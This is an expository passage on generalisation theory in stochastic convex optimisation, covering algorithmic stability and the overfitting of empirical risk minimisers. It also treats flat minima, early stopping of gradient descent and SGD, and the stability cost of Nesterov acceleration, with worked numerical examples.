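The right side is smallest at λ = 2L/√n, where both terms equal L/√n and the total is 2L/√n. With L = 1 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.02, the stability and optimisation error are each at most 0.01, and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02. No algorithm can guarantee less than 0.002, so regularised ERM is within a factor of ten of the best possible, and its rate is optimal. Burla and Livni credit the choice of λ proportional to 1/√n to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002).

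For the 100 tosses with 52 heads, λ = 0.2 and the output is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, whereas the plain ERM returned 1. Both outputs have the wrong sign, since the coin favours tails, but the excess risk falls from 0.04 to 0.024. The bound on γ is 0.1, compared with γ = 2 for the plain ERM.

### A minimiser that overfits

Without a regulariser, the traditional justification of ERM is uniform convergence rather than stability. With enough examples, F_S is close to F at every parameter at once. If the two never differ by more than ε/2, any ERM has excess risk at most ε. Getting them this close takes on the order of d/ε² examples for Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, up to logarithmic factors.

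In binary classification and regression, uniform convergence is also necessary for any method to learn. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) showed that it is not necessary for convex problems. Stochastic gradient descent reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension, even when uniform convergence fails and an ERM can overfit badly.

Their basic example is easy to check. Let z be a vector of d = 2^n independent fair bits, and let the loss be

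f(w, z) = ½ Σ_i z(i) w(i)².

This loss is convex, 1-Lipschitz and 1-smooth on the unit ball, and w = 0 minimises the population risk. A given coordinate is zero in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n coordinates, so with probability at least 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 at least one of them, say I, is zero throughout the sample. Let e_I be the vector with a 1 in position I and zeros elsewhere. Its empirical risk is zero, so it is an ERM. But a fresh example has z(I) = 1 with probability 1/2, so the population risk of e_I is 1/4.

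The origin is also an ERM here, and it has no excess risk. Adding to the loss a tiny term that pulls every coordinate towards 1 makes the minimiser unique, but its population risk is still large. Each observed coordinate stays close to zero because the sample penalises it, but nothing penalises coordinate I, so it moves towards 1. The empirical risk at the origin is higher than the minimum by only an exponentially small amount, so an optimiser that stops slightly short of the exact minimum may still generalise. The construction also needs about 10^30 coordinates for 100 examples.

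*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) replaces uniform convergence with stability as the general condition for learnability. It proves that a problem is learnable exactly when it has a stable asymptotic ERM. Learnable means that some rule's excess risk goes to zero at one rate for all distributions. An asymptotic ERM is a learning rule whose optimisation error goes to zero as n grows, though it need not be zero for any n. Stability here is an averaged condition, weaker than uniform stability. For convex Lipschitz losses, regularised ERM with λ = 2L/√n is a stable asymptotic ERM.

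### Feldman's function

The 2009 example needs exponentially many dimensions because it uses a separate coordinate axis for each direction about which the sample might give no information. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, noticed that these directions do not have to be perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for at least 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60° apart.

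Picture the unit sphere as a globe with that many marked points, no two of them closer than 60° apart. Each example is a landscape on the globe. The ground is at height 1/2, and hills of height 1 stand on a random half of the marked points. In symbols, the loss is

g_V(w) = max{1/2, max_{v ∈ V} v·w},

where V is the random half. A maximum of linear functions is convex, and here it is also 1-Lipschitz. At a marked point the loss is 1 if the point has a hill and 1/2 if it does not.

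Each marked point has no hill in any of the n examples with probability 2^(−n). When n ≤ d/6, at least one of the 2^(d/6) points has no hill in any example with probability above 1/2. Such a point has empirical risk 1/2, the lowest possible, but population risk 3/4. An ERM can therefore have excess risk 1/4 when the dimension is only six times the number of examples.

Describing one of these random landscapes takes 2^(d/6) bits, but Feldman's code-based version shows that ERM can also fail on much simpler losses. It uses an error-correcting code, a map G that turns a string of k signs into a string of 2k signs so that any two outputs differ in at least a fixed fraction ρ of their positions. The marked points are the outputs scaled to length 1, and each point's name is the string of k signs that produced it. There are only k different examples, and example i puts a hill on every point whose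 name has a plus in position i.

Suppose k = 4 and the sample contains examples 1 and 3. The point named (−, +, −, +) has a hill in examples 2 and 4 but not in 1 or 3, so it minimises the empirical risk. In general, the name of the bad minimiser has a minus for each example in the sample and a plus for each of the others. If the sample contains at most half of the k examples, this point has excess risk at least ρ/4. Good codes with a constant ρ and fast decoding exist for every k, so a computer can evaluate each loss in time proportional to d.

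Several natural remedies do not help:

- Smoothness. Feldman replaces each hill by a small rounded one that starts at ground level, so that no two hills touch. The loss is then 1-smooth, and for n ≤ d/6 some ERM still has excess risk 1/128.
- An ℓ1 regulariser, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, with λ up to 1/√d. On the part of the space where all coordinates are positive this penalty is linear. Feldman moves the construction there and subtracts the same linear function from every loss. Unlike (λ/2)‖w‖², the penalty has no curvature that could make the minimiser stable.
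- A low dimension, if the losses are bounded but not Lipschitz. On the unit disc one can put arbitrarily many marked points around the circle and make the hills as steep and narrow as necessary. For every n there is then a problem in two dimensions on which an ERM fails.

### The exact price of dimension

Feldman's landscapes also yield a lower bound for a smaller error ε if each marked point gets a hill with probability 2ε instead of 1/2. A point that no example covers has excess risk ε, because a hill of height 1/2 appears there with probability 2ε. Since hills are rarer, it takes more examples to cover every point, and some ERM has excess risk at least ε as long as n ≤ d/(32ε). Setting ε = d/(32n) shows that the worst ERM has excess risk at least d/(32n) once n is larger than d/8. A construction with biased coins adds the usual 1/√n term to the lower bound.

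Feldman left open whether the worst-case excess risk of an ERM is of order d/n + 1/√n, since the upper bound from uniform convergence was √(d/n). *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proved that every ERM has excess risk of at most this order, up to logarithmic factors, so Feldman's lower bound is tight up to those factors.

A short calculation explains why there are two terms. Let w° minimise the population risk, and let g_z be a subgradient of f(·, z) at w°. Write

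f(w, z) − f(w°, z) = g_z·(w − w°) + r(w, z).

By convexity the remainder r is never negative. The average of the g_z over the sample is within order L/√n of its expectation in any dimension, so the linear part contributes 1/√n for all w simultaneously. The dimension enters through the remainder. A non-negative quantity of size at most 4L with mean t has a sample average below t/2 with probability at most about e^(−nt/(32L)). For the sample average to be at least t/2 at every point of a fine grid, which has about n^d points, t must be of order L d log n/n. A parameter whose excess risk is larger than the two terms combined therefore has a higher empirical risk than w° and cannot be an ERM. Uniform convergence is slower because the loss itself can fluctuate in both directions by √(d/n), while a non-negative remainder with a small mean also has a small variance.

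The worst ERM is as good as regularised ERM, up to logarithmic factors, when d is at most about √n. With 10,000 examples and 100 dimensions, d/n and 1/√n are both 0.01, while uniform convergence guarantees only about 0.1. With 10,000 dimensions, neither the d/n bound nor uniform convergence guarantees anything.

### When every minimiser fails

In Feldman's problem, every loss function is minimised at the origin, so the origin is an ERM with no excess risk, and an algorithm that starts there would never leave. Feldman therefore asked whether a problem whose dimension is linear in the sample size could have a unique empirical risk minimiser that overfits, ideally one whose empirical risk is noticeably lower than that of any parameter that generalises.

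Burla and Livni (ICML 2026) answered both parts. For every n, there are a distribution and a 1-Lipschitz convex loss in dimension 6n such that, with probability at least 1/2 over the sample, every ε-ERM with ε up to a constant times n^(−3/2) has excess risk above a positive constant independent of n. The loss is also λ-strongly convex with λ = n^(−3/2), so the exact minimiser is unique. For n = 10,000, the problem has 60,000 dimensions and ε is of order one in a million.

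Adding a random linear term to Feldman's function, to tilt its floor towards the bad point, cannot remove the good minimisers. The bad point depends on the sample, so we cannot choose a tilt towards it in advance. The tilt also cannot line up with it by chance, since the sample average of a linear loss is within order 1/√n of its expectation in all directions at once.

Burla and Livni instead let the linear term record which examples are in the sample, and then convert that record into the bad point. There are k = 2n possible examples, all equally likely. The parameter has two parts: a message m with k coordinates and a code part u with 2k coordinates. The loss on example i is

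f(w, i) = h(u, i) − m·δ_i + max{p(u, m), 0} + (κ/2)‖m‖² + (λ/2)‖u‖²,

where h is Feldman's code-based function with its floor lowered to suit a shorter u, and κ is about 9/√n.

The message comes from the vectors δ_i. All entries of δ_i equal 1/n, except entry i, which equals 1/n − 2. These vectors average to zero over all 2n examples, so they do not affect the population risk. Entry i of their sum over a sample is 1 minus twice the number of times example i occurs, so it is +1 if the example is not in the sample and −1 or less if it is. For the sample {1, 3} with k = 4, the sum is (−1, +1, −1, +1). Minimising the empirical risk pushes m in this direction, and the signs of m then identify Feldman's bad point.

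The link between the parts is the function

p(u, m) = max over sign strings s of { a m·s − b u·G(s) },

with G(s) scaled to length 1, a = 1/(2n) and b much smaller. For a given m, the product m·s is largest when s matches the signs of m. The term with b is too small to change that choice, so the maximum picks out the name of the bad point. What remains is a linear term −b u·G(s), which makes the loss go down as u moves towards the bad point. Since p is a maximum of linear functions, the loss is still convex.

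The code part then moves along G(s) until the regulariser (λ/2)‖u‖² balances the pull, at u = (b/λ)G(s). At this point h is still at its floor on every example in the sample, but above it on at least half of all examples. The excess risk is at least ρb/(4λ).

The exponent 3/2 comes from how large b can be. Each entry of m is of order 1/√n, because κ keeps the length of m bounded by a constant. Changing one sign in s therefore lowers the maximum by about a/√n, which is of order n^(−3/2), and b must not exceed that order if it is to leave the choice of s unaffected. If b and λ are both of order n^(−3/2), then b/λ is a constant and so is the excess risk. Burla and Livni use strong convexity again to extend this from the exact minimiser to ε-ERMs. An ε-ERM is within √(2ε/λ) of the minimiser, so a Lipschitz population risk cannot be much lower there than at the minimiser if ε is a small multiple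 of λ.

Their proof yields an excess risk of only about ρ/12,000 for ε-ERMs after rescaling the loss to be 1-Lipschitz. Since ρ is less than 1/2, this exceeds 1/√n only when n is above 500 million. For the exact minimiser alone, a smaller λ raises the guaranteed excess risk to ρ/84.

Some researchers suspect that large neural networks generalise because most parameter settings that fit the data are good, whichever algorithm finds them. In Burla and Livni's problem, a randomly chosen minimiser of the empirical risk would always fail to generalise, as would any algorithm that pushes the empirical risk low enough, including gradient descent run for long enough. Regularised ERM and one pass of SGD still achieve a 1/√n rate on this problem. It was designed to be bad, though, and typical convex problems may have good minimisers.

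When ε is of order 1/√n, every problem has an ε-ERM that generalises, namely the minimiser of the regularised empirical risk. For n = 10,000, this leaves a range of ε between 0.000001 and 0.01, up to constants, in which nobody knows whether there is a problem where every ε-ERM fails to generalise.

### How much curvature is enough?

Burla and Livni also prove that for larger λ, between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), some λ-strongly convex problem in dimension 6n has an ERM with excess risk of order 1/(λn^1.5). The upper bound from stability, 1/(λn), is larger by a factor of √n.

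For λ ≥ 1/√n, a fair coin shows that the upper bound is tight. Let the loss be −zw/2 + (λ/2)w² with z = ±1. The ERM is z̄/(2λ), cut off at ±1, where z̄ is the sample mean. The best parameter is 0, and the expected excess risk is about 1/(8λn). Once λ drops below 1/√n, the cut-off stops the fair coin's excess risk from growing, but a slightly biased coin gives 1/√n, whatever λ is. The construction of Burla and Livni gives 1/(λn^1.5), which improves on the biased coin only for λ between n^(−3/2) and 1/n.

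With n = 10,000, L = 1 and constants dropped, the bounds on the excess risk of the ERM are:

| λ | Upper bound, 1/(λn) | Lower bound from a coin | Lower bound of Burla and Livni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | vacuous | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | vacuous | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | vacuous | 0.01 | 1 |

When λ = 0.00001, the stability bound on the excess risk is 2/(0.00001 × 10,000) = 20, which is vacuous. The lower bound is of order 1/(0.00001 × 1,000,000) = 0.1, ten times the error of a well-regularised ERM. ERM therefore cannot achieve the optimal rate with so little curvature, but the two bounds don't determine whether its error stays well below a constant. Burla and Livni's example is λ = n^(−1.01), just inside the range where their lower bound is larger than the coin's. The excess risk is then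 at least of order n^(−0.49), slightly worse than 1/√n.

The upper and lower bounds are furthest apart around λ = 1/n, where the upper bound is a constant and the lower bound is 1/√n. Burla and Livni ask whether some strongly convex problem forces an excess risk of 1/(λn) throughout the range of λ.

### Does it help to pick a flat minimiser?

If some minimisers generalise and others don't, ERM might still generalise with a rule for choosing among them. One popular rule is to prefer flat minimisers, which remain approximate minimisers when the parameter moves a little. In many experiments with neural networks, flat minimisers have been associated with better results on new data, and sharpness-aware training methods are designed to find them.

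Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, test the idea on convex, smooth, non-negative losses with a strict definition. A minimiser is R-flat if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance R of it. They adapt the example with 2^n random bits from 2009. One extra coordinate, numbered d + 1, appears in every example, and the loss is

f(w, z) = ½ max{0, √(Σ_i z(i) w(i)² + w(d+1)²) − R}².

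Let I again be a coordinate that is zero in the whole sample. The empirical risk is zero everywhere within distance R of e_I, so e_I is as flat as a minimiser of this problem can be. But half of all fresh examples have z(I) = 1, so e_I has excess risk (1 − R)²/4, which is at least 1/16 for R up to 1/2. The parameter whose only non-zero entry is R, in the extra coordinate, is a sharp minimiser with zero excess risk. It lies on the edge of the flat region, and moving outwards by δ raises the loss by δ²/2, the steepest rise that a 1-smooth loss allows.

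The example shows that flatness does not guarantee generalisation, but it does not show that all flat minimisers are bad, since the origin is flat and generalises well. An algorithm that searches for flatness might still find a good minimiser. Sharpness-aware gradient descent takes the gradient at the worst point within a distance r of the current parameter instead of at the parameter itself. Schliserman and colleagues prove that it finds flat minima. When r exceeds R by no more than about 1/√T, the largest empirical risk within distance r of its output falls like 1/T.

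They then construct a problem, made of T separate copies of the bad example, on which the algorithm's excess risk is of order η²(r − R)²T. At each step the worst nearby point lies along the bad direction of a new copy, and the algorithm moves η(r − R) in that direction. After T perpendicular moves, it is η(r − R)√T away from where it started. With a constant step size and r = R + 1/√T, that distance is a constant, so the output is flat and has constant excess risk.

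SAM, the method people use in practice, needs less computation because it replaces the search for the worst point with a single step of length r along the normalised gradient. On some problems it ends at a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. It can also have an excess risk of order η²r²T when R = 0.

A stability argument gives an upper bound for both methods. With T = n steps, a step size of order 1/β and r within order 1/√n of R, the expected population risk is of order β/n + βr²n. Plain gradient descent, which corresponds to r = 0, has only the β/n term on these problems. The extra term doesn't change the order of the bound if r is at most about 1/n, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. The lower bounds for both methods need 2^n T dimensions. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a smaller dimension suffices and whether there are problems where every flat minimiser overfits.

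## How stable is gradient descent on smooth convex losses?

Regularisation makes the exact minimiser stable, but it changes the objective. Gradient descent can be stable on the original objective if it stops early enough. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved this for SGD on smooth convex losses, with a bound on γ proportional to the total step length ηT. Earlier stability results mostly covered exact minimisers. Their proof instead follows the optimiser step by step, using the fact that a gradient step on a smooth convex function never moves two points further apart.

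### Why a gradient step is non-expansive

In one dimension, a gradient step maps u to u − ηf′(u), and the slope of this map is 1 − ηf″(u). If f is convex and β-smooth, f″ lies between 0 and β, so the slope lies between 1 − ηβ and 1. When η ≤ 2/β, the slope is always between −1 and 1, so the step never increases the distance between two points.

A gradient step can push points apart if η > 2/β or the loss is not convex. On the parabola (β/2)u² with η > 2/β, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. On the upside-down parabola −(β/2)u², which is not convex, the update map has slope 1 + ηβ, so every step pushes points apart.

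In d dimensions, write g_u for the gradient of f at u. Every function that is convex and β-smooth on the whole space satisfies

(g_u − g_v)·(u − v) ≥ (1/β)‖g_u − g_v‖².

To prove it, fix v and let h(x) = f(x) − g_v·x. This function is also convex and β-smooth, and its gradient is zero at v, so v minimises it. Because h is β-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/β from u lowers it by at least ‖∇h(u)‖²/(2β), and h cannot fall below h(v). Since ∇h(u) = g_u − g_v, it follows that h(v) ≤ h(u) − ‖g_u − g_v‖²/(2β). Exchanging u and v gives a second inequality, and adding the two cancels the function values and proves the claim.

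Now expand the squared distance after one step from each point:

‖(u − ηg_u) − (v − ηg_v)‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2η(g_u − g_v)·(u − v) + η²‖g_u − g_v‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g_u − g_v‖².

When η ≤ 2/β, the last term is never positive, so the distance does not grow. The logistic loss has β = 1/4, so this holds for any step size up to 8.

Projection onto the unit ball also never increases the distance between two points. Let p and q be the points of the ball nearest to a and b. Because p is the nearest point to a, the vector a − p never makes an acute angle with the direction from p to another point of the ball, so (a − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. Similarly, (b − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding these gives ‖p − q‖² ≤ (a − b)·(p − q), and so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖. Rounding, however, can send two nearby points to different grid points, which makes Shin and Park's rounded gradient descent unstable.

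### Two runs on neighbouring samples

Let S and S′ differ in one place, where S has z and S′ has z′. Run GD on both from the same starting point, and call the iterates w_t and w_t′. The gradient that drives the run on S′ is

∇F_S′(w_t′) = ∇F_S(w_t′) + (1/n)[∇f(w_t′, z′) − ∇f(w_t′, z)].

So the run on S′ takes a gradient step on F_S, just like the other run, plus an extra displacement of length at most 2ηL/n. The shared step does not increase the distance between the runs. The extra displacement increases it by at most 2ηL/n, and after T steps

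‖w_T − w_T′‖ ≤ 2ηLT/n, hence γ ≤ 2ηL²T/n.

Chen and colleagues state this bound for GD with η ≤ 1/β, but the argument works for η up to 2/β. The bound does not depend on the dimension, and it depends on β only through the limit on the step size.

For SGD, we compare two runs that use the same random indices. At each step, with probability 1 − 1/n, they draw an example that the two samples share, and the same non-expansive update moves them no further apart. With probability 1/n they draw the replaced example, and the two gradients, each of length at most L, can increase the distance between the runs by up to 2ηL. The expected increase per step is again at most 2ηL/n, which gives the same bound, γ ≤ 2ηL²T/n. If the step size changes over time, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT.

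GD and SGD reach this bound in different ways. With n = 10,000 and T = 1,000, two GD runs may drift apart a little at every step, up to a distance of 0.2ηL. Two SGD runs have about a 90% chance of being identical because neither has drawn the replaced example. In the other 10% of cases, they can be 2ηL apart or more. The stability of SGD is therefore an average over its random indices, and a particular run can be much less stable than that average.

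Averaging the iterates halves the bound, because the distance between the runs after t steps is at most 2ηLt/n and the mean of t over T steps is about T/2. Hardt and colleagues prove the version for SGD.

To check the growth with T on real data, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 examples from a breast cancer dataset with η = 0.1, replaced one example, refitted the model, and measured the distance between the two parameters. They repeated this 50 times. The distance grew in proportion to T for both GD and SGD with a fixed step size. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 20 features, the measured stability of GD grew at the predicted rate and then levelled off late in training, while the bound kept rising.

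### Curvature stops the growth

The bound keeps rising because a non-expansive step may preserve every difference between the two runs forever. If each loss is λ-strongly convex, a step shrinks old differences. To see by how much, write f(w) = h(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where h is convex and (β − λ)-smooth. Then

w − η∇f(w) = (1 − ηλ)[w − (η/(1 − ηλ))∇h(w)].

The bracket is a gradient step on h with a slightly larger step size, and it is non-expansive as long as η ≤ 2/(β + λ). The whole step therefore multiplies distances by at most 1 − ηλ. Each step still adds at most 2ηL/n, so the distance never exceeds the sum of a geometric series, and

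γ ≤ (2L²/(λn))·(1 − (1 − ηλ)^T) ≤ 2L²/(λn).

Hardt and colleagues prove the final bound for projected SGD with η ≤ 1/β and any number of steps. It equals the bound for the exact minimiser in the previous section, as one would expect, since GD converges to this minimiser as T grows.

The bound grows roughly as 2ηL²T/n at first and levels off once ηT reaches about 1/λ. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and λ = 0.01, it levels off at 0.02, and with η = 1 it reaches most of that value in 200 steps. If the curvature comes from a regulariser, L is again the Lipschitz constant of the original loss.

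For GD, it is enough for only the average loss to be strongly convex, because each step uses that average. A single squared loss (w·x − y)² is flat in every direction perpendicular to x, but the average of many such losses can curve in all directions. This is a plausible reason for the levelling-off in the simulation of Chen and colleagues, which used 100 times as many examples as features.

SGD is harder to analyse because each step depends on the curvature of only one example. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study linear models whose loss has curvature as a function of the prediction, with data that spread out in all the directions they span. For Gaussian data with more than ten features and at least twice as many examples as features, a regularisation weight as small as order 1/n⁴ keeps the stability, averaged over samples, at order 1/n for any T. However, the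 theorem limits the step size to a multiple of that weight. With a weight of 1/n⁴, reaching ηT = √n would take about n^4.5 steps, or 10^18 for 10,000 examples.

### How long to train

Without strong convexity, T has to balance two errors. For GD with η ≤ 1/β on smooth losses, the optimisation error is at most 1/(2ηT). Adding the stability bound gives

expected excess risk ≤ 2ηL²T/n + 1/(2ηT).

The right side depends on η and T only through their product. It is smallest at ηT = √n/(2L), where both terms equal L/√n and the total is 2L/√n. Stopping early at the right time gives the same guarantee as regularised ERM with the best λ.

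For n = 10,000 and L = 1, the best total step length is 50, the stability and the optimisation error are each at most 0.01, and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02. For the logistic loss, where η may be as large as 4, GD reaches this total step length in 13 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest using the balance between stability and optimisation error as a stopping rule, since it requires only estimates of L, β and the distance to the minimiser.

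SGD has an extra term, because the noise in its gradients does not shrink as it approaches the minimum. For the averaged iterate the total is

expected excess risk ≤ 1/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + ηL²T/n.

After K passes, meaning T = Kn steps, the best step size makes this bound L√(2 + 1/K)/√n. With 10,000 examples and L = 1, that is 0.0173 for one pass and 0.0145 for ten. Earlier guarantees for SGD covered only a single pass, where each example is new to the algorithm. There, a separate argument gives L/√n = 0.01, which is smaller than both bounds. The stability argument also covers several passes, which is how people usually train, but its step size must shrink as the number of passes grows.

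No algorithm can guarantee less than about 0.2L/√n, so at the best ηT these bounds are within a factor of ten of optimal. This comparison does not settle whether GD gets worse with longer training, as the term ηT/n suggests.

### A linear loss attains the stability bound

Let f(w, z) = −Lzw with z = ±1. This is the coin example from the first section, up to a constant and a factor L. As in that example, GD without projection moves at a constant speed and reaches w_T = ηLTz̄, where z̄ is the sample average.

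Chen and colleagues compare a sample in which every example is +1 with one that has a single −1. The averages are 1 and 1 − 2/n, so the outputs are exactly 2ηLT/n apart and the loss at any test point differs by exactly 2ηL²T/n. The upper bound therefore cannot be improved, even by a constant factor.

With projection onto the unit ball, both of these runs hit the boundary at w = 1 soon after ηT = 1/L, and the difference between them disappears. The difference persists for the nearly balanced samples that made the coin's ERM unstable, in which +1 leads or trails by a single toss. Their averages are 1/n and −1/n, so the two runs move slowly in opposite directions. They are 2ηLT/n apart until ηT = n/L, when they reach the two ends of the domain and the loss at a test point differs by 2L, its full range. So on the unit ball too, the worst-case stability of the last iterate is exactly the smaller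 of 2ηL²T/n and 2L, except that the constant depends on the parity of n.

The same loss gives a lower bound for SGD. Each draw of the replaced example pushes the unprojected runs 2ηL further apart, and the expected number of draws is T/n, so the expected distance between the runs is 2ηLT/n. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, L/(2n) times the sum of the step sizes, with a loss that is curved in every direction except one. Only the replaced example has a gradient in the flat direction, so nothing undoes the difference it causes, and the stability grows with T.

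For strongly convex losses, they show that some problem has γ ≥ 1/(16λn) when η = 1/(2β). Their example has λ = β/2, so its curvature varies by at most a factor of two, but the regularised coin example works for every λ. Adding (λ/2)w² to the coin's loss makes the GD output (Lz̄/λ)(1 − (1 − ηλ)^T), as long as it stays inside the domain. Replacing one toss then changes the original loss by exactly the upper bound above.

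### Does the error itself grow?

Stability is a worst case over samples, and the nearly balanced samples in the last example are not typical. For the generalisation gap, we have to average over samples. Take a fair coin and GD without projection. The population risk is zero everywhere, and the empirical risk of the output is −Lz̄·ηLTz̄ = −ηL²Tz̄². Since z̄² has mean 1/n,

expected generalisation gap = ηL²T/n.

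This is half the bound on γ, so the dependence on η, T and n is tight for the gap as well. Shin and Park credit the general lower bound of order ηT/n to Nikolakakis and co-authors.

The fair coin has no excess risk, however. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed this gap in a paper that appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025. For GD and SGD without projection, with η between 1/T and a constant, they find one-dimensional convex 1-smooth problems with excess risk at least of order

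1/(ηT) + ηT/n.

This matches the upper bound for every ηT, not just at the best one. (Realisable problems, which they also study, allow faster rates.)

The two terms come from different problems. The term 1/(ηT) appears even without randomness. Suppose every example has the loss (w − 1)²/(2ηT). Each GD step closes a fraction 1/T of the remaining distance to the minimiser at 1, so after T steps about 1/e of the initial distance remains and the excess risk is about 0.07/(ηT).

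For the term ηT/n, Zhang, Teng and Zhang use the fact that a sample average is unlikely to be very close to its mean. With constant probability, the sample's gradient points the wrong way by order 1/√n, and GD keeps following it. A small change to the fair coin shows the effect. Let

f(w, z) = −zw + H(w)/√n,

where H(w) is w²/2 for |w| ≤ 1 and |w| − 1/2 beyond that. The population risk is H(w)/√n, and its minimum is at 0, where GD starts. But if |z̄| is larger than 1/√n, which happens for about 32% of samples, the pull of the sample is stronger than the pull back towards 0. GD then moves away from the best parameter at a constant speed. For ηT well above √n its average distance from 0 is about 0.17ηT/√n, and the population risk rises by 1/√n for each unit of distance. The expected excess risk is therefore about 0.17ηT/n.

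### The objection about unbounded domains

Burla and Livni object that examples of this kind reveal little about GD as a learning algorithm. The excess risk reaches a constant only if the parameter travels a distance of order √n, and the losses on single data points grow with that distance. In the example above, with n = 10,000 and ηT = 1,000,000, the average distance is about 1,700 and the excess risk is about 17. Without a bound on the domain, the losses can be arbitrarily large and no algorithm can guarantee a small error for all distributions. Burla and Livni conclude that the examples reflect an ill-posed problem rather than a weakness of GD.

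If GD is projected onto the interval from −1 to 1, H is at most 1/2, so the excess risk in the example never exceeds 1/(2√n) = 0.005, however long GD runs. GD reaches the edge of this interval when ηT is of order √n, which is also when the term ηT/n starts to dominate the upper bound. The projected example therefore can't show the overfitting that this term allows.

The lower bound is still correct despite this objection. It shows that gradient descent without projection, which many people use, needs early stopping in the worst case. But it leaves open whether projected gradient descent on smooth losses can overfit when ηT is far above √n.

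Better stability analysis cannot settle this, because the coin example attains the stability bound on the unit ball until the bound becomes vacuous. Any improvement has to come from averaging over samples or from another property of the losses. Some improvement is possible in low dimension. Once ηT exceeds √n, the output of GD is an ε-ERM with ε below 1/√n. The argument of Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff for exact minimisers, described in the previous section, extends to such near-minimisers and bounds their excess risk by order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. A problem on the unit ball with excess risk of order ηT/n would therefore need dimension at least of order ηT, again up to logarithmic factors, which rules out one-dimensional examples.

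Projected GD eventually overfits on some smooth problems in high dimension. One is the 2009 example with 2^n random bits, but its extra term is so small that GD takes exponentially long to reach the bad minimiser. Burla and Livni's lower bound for projected GD, √(ηT/n^1.5), needs only 6n dimensions, but it relies on losses with kinks. They call extending it to smooth losses an important challenge.

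The table shows excess risk bounds for n = 10,000 and L = 1, with constants dropped. The last column uses the 1/(ηT) example for short training and the two biased coins from the first section for long training.

| ηT | Upper bound | Lower bound, no projection | Lower bound, unit ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
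| 1,000,000 | 100 (vacuous on the unit ball) | 100 | 0.01 |

On the unit ball, the upper and lower bounds agree for ηT up to 100, but at ηT = 10,000 (10,000 steps with η = 1) they differ by a factor of 100. An example that raises the lower bound to match the upper bound would need a smooth loss in thousands of dimensions on which GD reaches a bad minimiser in a number of steps polynomial in n.

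## Do faster optimisers have to be less stable?

On smooth convex losses, GD has an optimisation error of at most 1/(2ηT) and a stability of at most 2ηL²T/n. Nesterov's 1983 accelerated gradient method has an optimisation error of order 1/T², the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients. In 2018 Chen and colleagues proved that a faster method must be less stable after the same number of steps.

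### The price of speed

The expected excess risk is at most the sum of stability and optimisation error. For any algorithm, the worst-case expected excess risk is at least c/√n, where c = L/(2√6) comes from the two-coin argument. So worst-case stability and worst-case optimisation error must sum to at least c/√n for every algorithm, T and n.

Now suppose that a method has optimisation error at most e(T), whatever the sample size, and stability at most s(T)/n. Then

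e(T) + s(T)/n ≥ c/√n for every n.

The method's error does not depend on n, so we can pick the n that makes the inequality most demanding. At n = (2s(T)/c)², rounded to a whole number, the right side is c²/(2s(T)) and the stability term is c²/(4s(T)). What remains is

e(T) · s(T) ≥ c²/4 = L²/96.

A method with error of order 1/T therefore needs s(T) of order at least T, and one with error of order 1/T² needs s(T) of order at least T². For GD, the product of the two upper bounds is L², so GD is within a factor of about 100 of the limit for every T.

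The inequality also limits how fast a stable method can converge. Chen and colleagues apply it to SGD with step sizes proportional to t^(−α), whose stability is of order T^(1−α)/n. They show that its optimisation error can fall no faster than 1/T^(1−α), which matches the known upper bound for α between 2/3 and 1 and confirms a 2011 conjecture of Moulines and Bach. For SGD with a constant step size, the limit is correct but loose, because the error does not fall to zero.

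Both worst cases are taken over all losses, so a method can be both fast and stable on a particular problem. For strongly convex losses, speed need not have a drawback, because the stability of GD levels off as the number of steps grows and the best possible excess risk is of order 1/n.

### Nesterov's method on quadratic losses

Nesterov's method takes each gradient at a look-ahead point v_t, which it finds by continuing in the direction of the last move:

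w_t = v_{t−1} − η∇F_S(v_{t−1}), v_t = w_t + μ_t(w_t − w_{t−1}), with μ_t = (t − 1)/(t + 2).

The momentum weight μ_t rises towards 1, so old gradients continue to affect the updates for many steps. For η ≤ 1/β and a minimiser within distance 1 of the start, the optimisation error is at most 2/(ηT²).

The coin loss −Lzw shows what momentum does to stability. Its gradient is constant, and without projection the steps of Nesterov's method grow in length, from η times the gradient at first to (t + 2)/4 times that at step t. After T steps the method has travelled (T² + 5T + 2)/8 times the length of one gradient step, where GD would have travelled T times that length. Replacing one toss changes the gradient by 2L/n, so the stability is exactly

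ηL²(T² + 5T + 2)/(4n).

After 100 steps, Nesterov's method is 13 times less stable than GD on this loss.

Chen and colleagues proved an upper bound of 4ηL²T²/n for all convex quadratic losses, so the accelerated method attains the limit on this class up to a constant. With n = 10,000 and L = η = 1, the sum of its bounds on error and stability is smallest after about 8 steps, at 0.057. For GD, the sum is smallest after 50 steps, at 0.02. Both minimum sums are of order 1/√n, but the accelerated method reaches that rate in order n^(1/4) steps and GD in order √n. The accelerated method loses stability faster, but this does no harm if training stops correspondingly early.

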